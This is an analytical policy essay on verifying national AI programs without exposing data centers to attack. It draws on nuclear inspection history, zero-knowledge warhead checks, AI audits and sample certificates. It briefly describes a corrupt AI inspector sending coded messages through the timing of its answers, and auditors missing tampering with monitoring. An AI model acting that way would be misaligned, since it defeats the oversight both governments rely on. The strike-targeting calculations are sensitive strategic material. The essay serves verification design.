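On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor near Baghdad that France had supplied to Iraq. IAEA inspectors had visited it, but Israel could find it without them because the building was large and the reactor's sale was public knowledge. Israel timed the strike to come before the reactor started operating, because bombing it later could have spread radioactive material. It could estimate the start date from the progress of construction. The inspectors had found no diversion of nuclear material, but Israel worried mainly about what Iraq would do with the reactor later, which inspections could not settle.

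The bombing of Iraq in December 1998 gives more support to the fear of inspectors. American and British forces struck for four days after the chief UN weapons inspector reported that Iraq was not cooperating. According to Coe and Vaynman, who draw on research by Gregory Koblentz, the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting against Saddam Hussein. The office that concealed Iraq's weapons programs also protected Saddam, so inspectors could hardly investigate the concealment without learning about his security. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but inspecting them would have revealed how he guarded himself.

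The strikes hit security and military sites as well as suspected weapons facilities. This is consistent with Iraq's fears, but the United States could have identified the targets without inspections, using satellites, intercepted communications and defectors. The inspections probably added most to US knowledge of people and security arrangements. They could not have led the United States to active weapons programs, because Iraq had suspended those by 1996.

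Coe and Vaynman say Koblentz also found no evidence for the common explanation that Saddam stayed ambiguous about his weapons to deter Iran, whereas captured recordings show Saddam's officials discussing whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Many American officials took Iraq's obstruction as a sign that it was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the tradeoff, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and avoided the 2003 war. This assumes that fear of Iraq's weapons was the real motive for the invasion, which scholars dispute.

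On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board passed a resolution accusing Iran of ignoring its nuclear obligations. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States later struck the nuclear sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. CNA's *Iran says it cannot guarantee safety of UN nuclear inspectors, suspends cooperation* reports that Iran called the resolution an "excuse" for the war and that Iranian lawmakers voted to suspend cooperation with the agency. Iran also accused the agency of aiding the attackers. *UN nuclear chief says inspectors working in Iran* (Massoud, 2025) reports that Rafael Grossi, who leads the IAEA, rejected this accusation "vigorously" and said nobody could believe that an IAEA report would trigger military action.

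Grossi's answer addresses the charge that the agency gave the attackers a reason to strike, but not the charge that it helped them target the sites. It is hard to argue that the agency revealed the sites' locations. Inspectors went to Natanz and Fordow because others had already found them. An Iranian opposition group exposed Natanz in 2002, and American, British and French leaders announced in 2009 that their intelligence services knew about Fordow.

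A third enrichment plant, at Isfahan, is an even clearer case. Iran told the agency about it on 12 June 2025, and the bombing began the next day, when inspectors were due to visit. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access*, cites a Reuters report that diplomats suspect the plant lies in a tunnel network that the attackers targeted. Inspectors had never seen the plant and still did not know its exact location in November 2026, so they could not have guided anyone to it.

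They did know how much uranium Iran had. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) gives the agency's estimate of the stockpile on the day the war began as 440.9 kilograms, enriched to up to 60 percent. Such figures showed how short Iran's breakout time had become. The agency's accurate reporting may therefore have raised the Iranian program's enemies' estimate of the danger (p in the decision model) more than it raised the chance that an attack would succeed (q).

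Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear facilities again in the war that began on 28 February 2026, even though inspectors had lost access to the main sites in June 2025. The attackers still had what they had learned earlier, so the attacks do not prove that inspections had been harmless. But a country that has already revealed a fixed site gains little protection by shutting inspectors out later.

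Iran had another reason to keep inspectors out after the strikes. Its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, rejected demands "to re-inspect the bombed facilities and complete the enemy's operations", according to Tawfeeq (2025), *Iran refuses inspection of nuclear sites until IAEA provides new guidelines*. An inspector who reports what survived tells the attacker whether it needs to strike again. An AI developer that admitted inspectors after sabotage would run the same risk.

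The loss of access also hurts Iran. In November 2026 the agency said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material from peaceful uses, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power plant, in September. That is not evidence of diversion, but if Iran's activities are peaceful, it no longer has independent inspectors who can confirm it.

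Coe and Vaynman judged the tradeoff in the 2015 Iran deal fairly mild because inspectors entered enrichment plants but not military bases, where they might have gathered targeting information. In 2025, the attackers bombed the plants. Disclosing a site that holds no other secrets can still be dangerous if the rival wants to stop the inspected activity itself, as it would with a data center training an AI system it feared.

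### What a rival would learn about an AI program

Some disclosures would mainly help a rival decide whether an attack is necessary, while others would help it choose a place and a time.

| Disclosure | Whether to attack | Where and when to attack | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability level of the best models | A great deal, if the rival trusts the tests | Little about where, but a high level suggests that time is short | Reassures if the level is low |
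| Scale of the whole program | A great deal | Little, unless the country has only a few large sites | Reassures if the scale is small |
| Scale of each site | Some | Which sites matter most | Does both |
| Schedule of training runs and new data centers | How long the rival can safely wait | When waiting would become too costly | Does both |
| Location | Little by itself | A great deal for hidden or inconspicuous sites | Mainly helps an attacker |
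| Key personnel | Little | Whose loss would hurt most | Mainly helps an attacker |
| Security arrangements | Little, though they may show that the models are hard to steal | What stands in an attacker's way | Mainly helps an attacker |

Information about personnel has real value to adversaries. In November 2026, Iran's envoy to the IAEA complained about reported American rewards for information on his country's nuclear scientists and sites, according to *Iran Rejects Unrestricted Nuclear Inspections Amid Attack Threats* in Al-Ahed News, a Lebanese outlet close to Hezbollah. Interviews with AI researchers could help inspectors look for secret projects, but publishing a list of key personnel would not reassure anyone.

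A rival with satellites probably already knows where most of the largest data centers are, so disclosing their locations is less sensitive than it may seem. India and Pakistan, though rivals, deliberately exchange lists of their nuclear facilities every year under an agreement not to attack them. A rival may not know, however, which data center houses the project it fears or how soon that project will succeed. Harack and colleagues say that states can already follow the broad outlines of one another's investments in computing and power without cooperation, but cannot reliably learn in detail what the computers are doing.

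Suppose a rival can see ten large data centers, one of which houses such a project, and can attack only two. Picking at random, it has a 20 percent chance of attacking the right one. If that attack would stop the project 80 percent of the time, q is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The feared loss is still 100 and the cost is still 20.

| What the rival learns | p | q | Expected benefit of attacking (p × q × 100) | Does it attack at a cost of 20? |
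|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.16 | 8 | No |
| The program is weaker than it feared | 0.3 | 0.16 | 4.8 | No |
| Which site matters | 0.5 | 0.8 | 40 | Yes |
| Both | 0.3 | 0.8 | 24 | Yes |

The rival could see all ten buildings from the start, but the state put itself in danger by revealing which one mattered. The rival attacks even after learning that the program is weaker than it feared, because it no longer has to guess which building to target.

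Information about timing is harder to classify. If a state's schedule shows that its next large training run is two years away, a rival knows it can wait. If the schedule shows that the run begins next month, the rival has a deadline for sabotage, much as Israel had a deadline for attacking the Osirak reactor before it started up. A state that publishes its schedule to reassure a rival in the early years will also lead the rival to expect one later.

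### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

Iran's strikes in the Gulf tested how easily an attacker can find a commercial data center. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began the new war, Iranian drones damaged three facilities run by Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing division. Amazon confirmed that drones "directly struck" two in the United Arab Emirates and that one landing nearby damaged a third in Bahrain, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* reports that a facility in Abu Dhabi and one in Bahrain were still mostly offline more than six months later. Some customers permanently lost data, according to Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery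 in Bahrain*.

Amazon does not usually say how many data centers it has, but Iran still found some of them. Mike Chapple, an information technology professor at the University of Notre Dame, told AP that such facilities are massive and hard to hide. Data centers built for AI tend to be far larger. Emirati officials have discussed putting some underground, which would protect them but also take away one way for rivals to estimate a program's size.

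Iran was retaliating in a war that had already begun, and the facilities provided ordinary cloud services, so these were not preventive attacks on an AI program. But the strikes show that a government may treat a commercial data center as a legitimate target, which weakens the argument that such attacks are unthinkable.

Iran's beliefs about what the buildings contained may have mattered more than their addresses. Its Revolutionary Guards said they chose the Bahrain facility because Amazon ran American military work there, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. Amazon declined to comment. An Air Force contractor said classified government work stayed in facilities in the United States, but contractors' data and non-operational data might have been affected. Credible evidence about what the facility did could have removed the Guards' stated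 reason for attacking it if they were sincere but wrong, and would have confirmed their choice of target if they were right.

### Separating whether from where and when

A state that wants to reassure its rival should reveal as much as possible about whether its program is dangerous and as little as possible about where and when an attack would work. It could try to do this by reporting national totals, delaying its reports or giving ranges instead of exact figures.

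National totals work best for a country with many similar sites. If it reports its total number of chips and the size of its largest training run, a rival can estimate its distance from the threshold without learning which building to target. This protection disappears if only one building is large enough for the run. A total can also reveal that a state has hidden chips. If a state declares 600,000 chips and its rival's satellites can account for only 500,000, the rival learns that there are another 100,000 to look for.

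During the war with Iran, companies that sell satellite images delayed releasing them. Planet Labs, an American company, held back new images of the Gulf states for 96 hours, citing the safety of people on the ground (TRT World, *Leading satellite firm holds Gulf states images for 96 hours*). A week later, after consulting experts inside and outside government, it extended the delay to two weeks and expanded it to cover Iran (The Spokesman-Review, *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*). In April, it agreed to an American government request to withhold the images indefinitely. SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported in July that Planet Labs was restoring them.

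The company evidently came to think that four days was too short, but it was protecting troops and equipment as well as buildings. Delay best protects things that move. It would do little to hide a data center, which will be in the same place two weeks later. Delay could help protect a training run, though, because an attacker can't use a report published after the run ends to time an interruption.

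Delay also makes the information less reassuring. If a breakout time of 12 months leaves a rival a warning margin of 6 months, a three-month reporting delay could cut that margin to 3 months. If a breakout time of 5 months leaves a margin of 2 months, the same delay would leave the rival one month short. Late reporting is therefore alarming only when a program is near the threshold. MIRI's draft treaty avoids this problem by requiring states to report monitored training runs in advance, which also gives inspectors the schedule.

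Secrecy justified by safety can also serve other purposes. In Space.com's *'It probably will start a precedent'*, Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation objected that Planet Labs' decision to withhold images seemed to affect what the American public could understand more than what happened on the battlefield. *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) cites a New York Times report in November of new American pressure on satellite companies. A government that delayed its AI reports for security reasons would also be suspected of having other motives.

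Ranges are the most promising of the three for a state that really is far behind. If its rival places the threshold at 10²⁷ FLOP, the state can report that its largest training run used less than 10²⁶ without giving the exact figure. A state at 5 × 10²⁶ cannot do this, because "less than 10²⁷" would not reassure the rival and a narrower range would alarm it. The rival would also learn that the program was advancing, and roughly when, each time the state moved from one published range to the next.

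None of these methods makes a report believable. To check a national total, someone has to count the chips at each site, and to check a range, someone has to see the exact figure. The state would still need a way for an inspector to see the details but pass on only the conclusion.

### Testing a disclosure before making it

A government could measure much of this risk before publishing anything. It could give one team of analysts the information it believes its rival already has, and a second team the same information plus the proposed disclosure. Each team would estimate how likely the program is to be near the threshold, then name the sites and dates it considers most important. The teams would work in secret, and the government would compare their answers with the truth.

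In the example of the ten data centers, a disclosure that lowered the estimated danger from 0.5 to 0.2 and raised the chance of picking the right site from 20 to 30 percent would reduce the expected benefit of attacking from 8 to 4.8, so the government could publish it. If the disclosure instead raised the chance of picking the right site to 90 percent, the benefit would rise to 14.4. That is still below the cost of 20, but the disclosure would make an attack more attractive, so the government should remove whatever gives the site away. The main difficulty is estimating what the rival already knows. A government that underestimates its rival's spies will overestimate the danger of its disclosures.

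Target files from the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and Iran in 2025 would help correct that error. If the United States and Israel released them, historians could see how many targets were identified through inspections and how many through satellites, spies or public records. States would have less reason to hide the scale and capability of their AI programs if few targets came from inspections. If many did, negotiators would know which kinds of access had helped the attackers.

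## Whether a third party can certify distance without exposing targets

A state could reduce the danger of disclosure by letting inspectors see the details of its AI program and tell its rival only their conclusion, for example that the program is more than a year from the threshold. Arms control specialists have worked on the similar problem of how a state can prove that a nuclear warhead is real without revealing its design.

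### How to check a warhead without seeing inside it

Suppose a treaty requires a state to dismantle some of its warheads, and its rival wants to be sure they are real and not empty shells. A neutron image of a warhead's interior would show whether it is real, but also how it works.

One solution is an information barrier, a machine that measures the object, analyzes the result and displays only "valid" or "invalid". But the inspectors may suspect the owner of rigging the machine to approve everything, and the owner may suspect the inspectors of rigging it to record secrets. In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston add that information barriers make inspection equipment more complex and harder to certify.

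Their alternative, which they published in Nature as *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), never records the secret at all. It borrows from cryptography the idea of a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a claim is true and tells them nothing else. The inspector compares a warhead with a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine:

1. The host (the warheads' owner) prepares several sets of detectors, which are tubes of gel in which neutrons create bubbles. The host secretly preloads each set with bubbles that form a negative image of the reference warhead.
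2. The inspector chooses at random which set to use on the reference warhead and which to use on the warhead under inspection.
3. The host sends a neutron beam through each warhead onto its detectors, which adds more bubbles.
4. Both sides count the bubbles. If a warhead matches the negative, every detector has about the same total, as if nothing had stood in the beam.

Suppose that total is 1,200. The host preloads 400 bubbles where the reference warhead lets through enough neutrons for 800, and 700 where it lets through enough for only 500. A genuine warhead brings both detectors to 1,200, which the inspector could have predicted, so she learns nothing about the design. A fake that lets through enough neutrons for 950 bubbles at the first position brings that detector to 1,350, which shows the inspector that it is not genuine.

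The inspector's random choice guards against a host who prepares a negative to match a fake, because the host would not know whether the inspector would use it on the fake or on the reference warhead. Glaser (2015) puts the inspector's confidence at 50 percent after one round and 95 percent after five.

In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016), Philippe, Goldston and colleagues tried the method on patterns of aluminum and steel cubes under a hood. A pattern identical to the reference passed. They easily detected fakes made by swapping the two sides or by adding or removing a steel cube. The result was less clear when they replaced one steel cube with an aluminum one, since a genuine object would look at least that different about 1.3 percent of the time. They recommended a stricter criterion or repeated tests for such cases. The experiment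 used no nuclear material and only one viewing angle and beam energy.

Later experiments made the comparison more sensitive to materials. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) tested a method that can distinguish isotopes. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) tested one that responds to both isotopes and shape. Both methods still require a genuine reference warhead. Under the 2019 proposal, inspectors would get this reference by visiting a missile base unannounced and picking a weapon at random, because a weapon in active service is probably real.

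A review from Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, shows why the reference matters. In *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues point out that the objects could all match one another because they were all empty containers. They also warn that when a test fails, the mismatch exposes part of the secret negative. If the neutron beam never came on, the inspector would see the whole negative.

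Both problems apply to AI. Inspectors have no reference program that everyone accepts as far from the threshold, so they would have to show that a program falls below a limit instead of comparing it with a known example. And a verdict may protect a state's secrets only if it is favorable.

### Inspecting AI without carrying away the secrets

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using an AI system as the inspector. They call the idea speculative but increasingly plausible. The system would analyze a data center's code and commands on site, then issue either a simple verdict on compliance or a report without confidential details. At best, the rival would learn only whether the facility was creating dangerous new models. Human inspectors could not protect confidential details as easily, because they might remember or leak what they saw.

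An AI inspector is a kind of information barrier and raises the same suspicions as other information barriers. The host will worry that the rival has trained it to leak secrets, and the rival will worry that the host has learned to fool it.

Harack and colleagues describe a setup that could reduce both worries. Some leading AI chips already support confidential computing, which lets two parties run a program on their combined data while each sees only the result. The developer's data center would record digital fingerprints of its work. The developer would later bring the work to a data center in a neutral country, where the fingerprints would prove it was the same. Both governments would review the inspection software beforehand. The developer would not see the rival's tests, the rival would not see the developer's models, and the system would delete the data afterward. Harack and colleagues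 think construction could begin immediately, but some security problems have no publicly known robust solution. Someone with physical access to the computers might also be able to defeat their protections.

If the software gave an ambiguous answer, human assessors could examine the material inside the facility and send out only a yes or no for each question. Harack and colleagues suggest that the signal could even be a flag visible from outside. Because the assessors would remember what they saw, they might have to accept a ban on working for governments or AI companies for some years. In extreme cases they might have to live in isolation, though Harack and colleagues think this would usually be unworkable.

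Even one-word answers can reveal a target. In the earlier example, the project a rival feared was in one of ten data centers. Four yes-or-no questions, starting with "Is it in one of these five?", would be enough to find it. The two governments would therefore have to agree on the questions in advance. They should also fix the dates of the answers, because a corrupt AI inspector could otherwise send coded messages through their timing.

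### How much an audit can rule out

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports an early trial of secure evaluation in which Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used secure features of Nvidia chips to protect each other's information. The trial covered only small systems that were not in production. The paper also defines four levels of assurance, which show what different kinds of audit could miss.

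| Level | What the auditors do | What they could still miss | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Test one system from outside, usually for a few weeks | Any deliberate concealment | Available |
| 2, moderate | Spend months with internal documents and staff | Undisclosed training runs and long-running concealment | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Monitor the company for years, with full access to its models | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Possibly early 2027 |
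| 4, very high | Add surprise inspections, independent teams and checks on hardware | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

The dates for levels 3 and 4 assumed that large investments would begin soon. Brundage and colleagues call level 4 "treaty-grade" and think the United States and China may need it to verify cooperation on AI safety. They say that a very skeptical party would not rely on level 3 when the stakes were very high, as they would be for a government deciding whether to attack. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that either level would cost several million dollars a year, far less than the data centers involved, so money should not be the main obstacle.

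Even level 4 covers only companies, so auditors could establish that every American AI company was far from the threshold and still know nothing about a secret government laboratory. A certificate for a rival country would also have to draw on the searches for hidden chips discussed above.

### Why a rival may ignore a domestic auditor

AI companies have recently promised to admit more outsiders. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Later that month, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The voluntary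 agreement provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump said he would name someone to oversee it.

These measures may help Americans trust their own companies, but Beijing would have several reasons to doubt a favorable verdict. The evaluators would work under American law, and the government could forbid them to mention classified projects. The companies might choose and pay the evaluators. The evaluators might also assess safety practices rather than distance from the threshold, and a company with excellent safety practices can be very close to the threshold.

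Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a program is dangerous, and that an honest auditor would clear a dangerous program 10 percent of the time and a harmless one every time. If the rival trusts the auditor and the auditor clears the program, the rival's estimate of the danger falls to 9 percent. If the rival thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the government controls the auditor and would make it clear any program, the estimate falls only to 35 percent.

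A rival would be much more likely to believe a government's own auditors if they reported that its program was near the threshold than if they reported that it was far away, because no government would want its auditors to invent the first finding. Domestic auditors can therefore alarm a rival more easily than they can reassure it. This is a reason to let the rival help choose the auditors, or at least check their methods, before they publish anything about distance from the threshold.

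### A sample certificate

A certificate meant for a rival government might look like this invented example, which covers a country that has accepted a limit on its AI chips.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Period | 1 January to 31 March |
| Scope | All AI development by the country's companies and government, at home and abroad |
| Largest training run | Less than 10²⁶ FLOP |
| AI chips | Within the agreed limit |
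| Share of AI research led by AI | Less than 25 percent |
| Shortest plausible breakout time | More than 12 months |
| Verdict | Far |
| Chance of detecting a violation at declared sites | At least 95 percent |
| Chance of detecting a large undeclared site | At least 70 percent |
| Date of issue | 30 April, with the next certificate due on 31 July |
| Grounds for early expiry | A larger training run, chips above the limit or refusal of access |

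The certificate would use national totals and broad bands, and it would omit locations, names and training schedules. It would give breakout time as more than 12 months, 6 to 12 months, or less than 6 months. The two governments would have to agree in advance on the threshold and on the most pessimistic assumptions inspectors should make about algorithms.

The inspectors report their chances of detecting a violation, rather than saying they are, for example, 90 percent confident that the program is harmless. Their confidence would depend on how suspicious they were at the start, and the rival may have been more suspicious. The rival can combine those chances with its own initial suspicion to calculate how confident it should be.

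The grounds for early expiry follow Brundage and colleagues' recommendation that audit findings lapse automatically when the facts behind them change. With quarterly certificates alone, if the country began a sprint on 1 April, the day after the inspection period ended, its rival would not learn of it from the next certificate until 31 July, four months later. If the rival then needed six months to decide and respond, a breakout time of 12 months would leave a margin of two months.

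### When "far" becomes "near"

The certificate names no targets, but a change in its verdict could still provoke an attack. Suppose a series of "far" verdicts has lowered the rival's estimate of p to 0.1. With the decision model's starting values, attacking has an expected benefit of 0.1 × 0.5 × 100 = 5, well below its cost of 20. A "near" verdict raises the estimate to 0.8 and the expected benefit to 40, so the rival attacks, even though it has learned nothing new about where to strike.

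Withholding unfavorable results would not help for long. A rival that had received ten favorable certificates would easily guess why the eleventh was missing. Marleau and colleagues note that a state might occasionally fail a warhead inspection on purpose to keep others uncertain. A state could likewise skip an AI certificate now and then so that a missing one proved nothing, but each omission would alarm its rival.

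Delaying the notice would leave a saboteur less time to act, but it would use up the warning margin, which is only two months in the example above. It would also make every "far" certificate less reassuring, because the rival would know that a worse one might already exist.

A duty to pause is more promising. Inspectors would first warn the state in private that it was about to lose its "far" verdict. The state would have a month to stop the training run or research that had brought it close, and the rival would then receive the verdict with proof of the pause. If "near, but paused" raised p only to 0.3, the benefit of attacking would be 15, still below the cost. The private month could give a dishonest state a head start, so inspectors would have to stay on site and alert the rival at once if work continued. A pause would give the two governments time to negotiate, but it would not lengthen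 breakout time, because the chips and the knowledge would remain in place.

The agreement could also require a month of consultation before any response. The state could use that month to explain an innocent cause, such as an unusually efficient training run for a weather model. Consultation is useful only if the rival can safely wait, and each added safeguard uses up some of the available time.

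| Step | Longest time in months |
|---|---|
| From the start of a sprint to the next certificate | 4 |
| Private warning and pause | 1 |
| Consultation | 1 |
| The rival's decision and response | 6 |
| Total | 12 |

The sample certificate's band of "more than 12 months" therefore leaves no margin. A threshold of 15 months would leave a margin of three months, but few programs might qualify. In the earlier breakout calculations, a program with spare chips to divert always fell short of 15 months. Even under a limit on chips, the program would qualify only if both governments ruled out the fastest rate of improvement in algorithms.

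Permanent inspectors could relax this requirement. If they noticed a sprint within two weeks, the total would fall to eight and a half months, and the original 12-month band would leave a margin of three and a half months. The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could show whether this arrangement is practical, even if Beijing did not trust their conclusions.

### Choosing the certifier

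| Certifier | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| International agency | Can also reassure countries outside the agreement | Both rivals must trust its staff not to leak |
| Neutral state | Neither rival controls the building or the computers | A rival could put pressure on the host or seize an opportunity to spy there |
| Joint teams from both rivals | Each government can rely on its own experts | The experts take home what they learn |
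| Software both sides have inspected | Can delete everything it has seen | Neither side can easily check the chips that run it |

Harack and colleagues think an international agency becomes more useful when three or more states take part, though they do not think every agreement needs one. They would prefer to put the computers for sensitive checks in a neutral country, under the control of both rivals. Nothing could enter or leave the building unless both agreed, and either might reserve the right to wipe or destroy the machines in an emergency.

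Both sides could build the inspection equipment together and keep it simple. *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, a 2015 article from the American Physical Society, reports this suggestion for warheads. If each side had seen the equipment being built, it could more easily confirm that what arrived was what it expected. The article also reports that there had been relatively little progress since the original proposal, and little need for it. This may be a warning for AI, since governments could need the equipment much sooner.

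The warhead method also suggests a way to check the chips. In the version Philippe and colleagues describe, the inspector picks some detectors for use and can take the others home to test. A host could likewise supply ten identical inspection computers and let the rival choose one at random to use, then take apart the other nine. If taking a computer apart always revealed tampering, a host that tampered with one would have a 10 percent chance of escaping detection, and a host that tampered with more than one would always be caught. The rival could use tests that destroy the chips, because the nine computers would not be needed for the inspection.

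Joint teams and jointly inspected software in a neutral country seem the best combination for the United States and China, because neither government would have to take an outsider's word. An agency could still observe the process. Marleau and colleagues point out that third parties may want proof that the two sides are not colluding to fake the results, and other countries would have the same concern if two AI powers vouched for each other.

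### Trials of the method and the verdict

Governments could test the technical part of this scheme on an old data center and models that are no longer secret. One team would run a forbidden training job and try to get a "far" verdict. Another would tamper with the inspection software and try to smuggle out the address of a chosen building. If both teams still failed after several months with full access to the software's code, the method would be ready for a trial with a rival. If either succeeded, governments would know what to fix before relying on the method.

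Predicting what leaders would do with a bad verdict is harder. Researchers could give the same simulated crisis to many groups of current and former officials, tell some that a rival's program was "near" and others that it was "near, but paused", and compare how often they chose to attack. They could also vary the length of the consultation. If the pause made little difference, a state approaching the threshold would be safer without a certificate. If it sharply reduced attacks, any agreement should include the duty to pause from the start, since a state would be reluctant to accept it once its program was close.

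## Whether leaving AI projects open to attack reassures rivals

Inspections and certificates are meant to convince a rival that an AI program is not yet dangerous. A state could also reassure its rival by making sure the rival could still stop the program later. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest this as a way to keep MAIM stable. Their precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to leave most of their territory undefended against each other's nuclear missiles.

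### What the ABM Treaty did

The treaty allowed each country to defend two areas, its capital and one field of long-range missiles, with up to 100 interceptors in each area. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one area. The Soviet Union kept its defenses around Moscow. The United States chose a missile field in North Dakota but shut down the defenses there in 1976, after a few months of full operation. Both countries also gave up interceptors based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers.

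Supporters of the treaty thought that defending cities could make a nuclear war more likely. Defenses that can stop 90 missiles hardly matter against an attack by 1,000. But if a state strikes first and destroys 900 of those missiles on the ground, the same defenses can stop all but 10 of the rest. A state with such defenses might be tempted to strike first, and its rival would build more missiles to overcome the defenses. If both sides' cities stayed exposed, neither could expect to survive a war it had started.

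Each country monitored the other with its own satellites and radars. The treaty banned deliberate concealment and interference with this monitoring, and it set up a commission to discuss suspected violations. In 1983, American intelligence discovered a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government did not admit the violation until 1989.

President George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and the withdrawal took effect six months later. He argued that the treaty prevented the country from defending itself against terrorists and "rogue states" that might acquire missiles, and that Russia was no longer an enemy. Russia responded by abandoning START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. It had no urgent reason to do more, since its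 arsenal could still overwhelm any defense the Americans were likely to build.

Historians disagree about why the United States and the Soviet Union accepted the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Some believe leaders had come to see mutual vulnerability as desirable. In 1967, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara argued publicly that a large American missile defense would only provoke the Soviets into building more missiles, and the treaty's preamble says that limiting defenses would reduce the risk of nuclear war. Others believe the two countries gave up defenses that did not work. Decoys and multiple warheads could defeat the interceptors, and the US Senate came within one vote of blocking the American system in 1969. Both countries also kept building missiles accurate enough to destroy the other's missiles in their silos, which is hard to explain if they were content to remain vulnerable.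 Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, similarly attributes nuclear vulnerability far more to the physics of missile defense than to any American desire to be vulnerable.

The dispute matters for AI because governments might choose vulnerability again if they chose it before because it made them safer. But if they only gave up defenses that did not work, a ban on fortifying data centers would last only as long as fortifying them was impractical.

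### Why a rival might wait

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states reach an understanding not to bury or fortify their data centers, which would be costly in any case. States would also build the data centers far from cities and might share an off-switch for dangerous projects. The idea is that a state does not need to attack now if it can still stop its rival later.

The decision model shows when leaving a program open to attack reassures a rival. Let q be an attack's chance of success today and r its chance next month, by which time the fearful state will know whether the program is dangerous. As before, L = 100, C = 20 and p = 0.5.

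| Chance of success today (q) | Chance next month (r) | Expected loss from attacking today | Expected loss from waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 25 | 15 | Wait |
| 50% | 50% | 45 | 35 | Wait |
| 10% | 10% | 65 | 50 | Wait |
| 90% | 60% | 25 | 30 | Attack |

The state waits in each of the first three cases because its chance of success will not fall. In general, if a later attack would still be worthwhile, waiting is better as long as

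q − r < C × (1 − p) / (p × L).

With these numbers, the state will tolerate a fall of up to 20 percentage points. If it fears a loss of 1,000, it will tolerate a fall of only 2 points.

A program can therefore be safe from attack without being easy to attack. The third row represents a program that is already well protected, and the rival leaves it alone because an attack would probably fail. But the rival feels less secure than it would if the program were exposed, because its expected loss from waiting is 50 instead of 15. It therefore has more reason to speed up its own program or to threaten something other than data centers. Hardening can provoke an attack while it is under way, so a ban on hardening is useful if the state has not yet begun.

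The table also assumes that the rival will notice the danger in time. In the first row, waiting is the better choice only if the chance of noticing in time is at least about 71 percent. If the feared loss is 1,000, that chance must be at least about 98 percent. Inspections are therefore still needed even if data centers are left exposed.

### Why data centers differ from cities

The ABM Treaty left cities exposed but let each country protect the weapons it would use to retaliate. Missiles could sit in hardened silos or in submarines, and one of the two areas each country could defend was a missile field. An attacker could destroy the other side's cities but would lose its own in retaliation. An agreement to leave data centers exposed would instead protect a state's ability to attack first, and the attacker might expect to survive. The United States and the Soviet Union also never had to attack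 each other's cities for the treaty to work, whereas a rival is supposed to attack a data center if it becomes alarmed enough.

Building data centers in remote places makes this difference larger. It would save lives in an attack, but it also gives the attacker less to lose. If C fell from 20 to 10 because few people lived nearby, the strike point in the basic model would fall from 0.4 to 0.2. Mueller mentions the opposite policy, putting likely targets near civilians to make a state's threat to retaliate more believable. Few governments would want to defend that policy to the people living there. Remote siting is probably still worthwhile, even though it makes an attack easier for a rival to justify, because a strike that kills thousands is much more likely to start a war than one that destroys only equipment.

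A data center that is open to attack by one rival is open to others too. If each rival had a 2 percent chance per year of attacking by mistake, the chance of at least one such attack in ten years would be 18 percent for a state with one rival and 45 percent for a state with three. Similarly, the United States left the ABM Treaty because its agreement with Moscow had left it exposed to countries that had never signed. An AI power that feared terrorists or a third country might also want to fortify its data centers, and its main rival would then see its own chance of a successful attack begin to fall. If the AI power gave six months' notice, the rival would know how long it had left to attack.

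Hendrycks and colleagues also want developers to keep dangerous models away from criminals and terrorists. The security measures this requires, such as disconnecting computers from the internet, screening staff and fixing software flaws, would also make it harder for a rival's intelligence agency to sabotage a developer covertly. The developer's buildings would still be exposed to missiles, leaving the rival with only the most dangerous steps on the escalation ladder.

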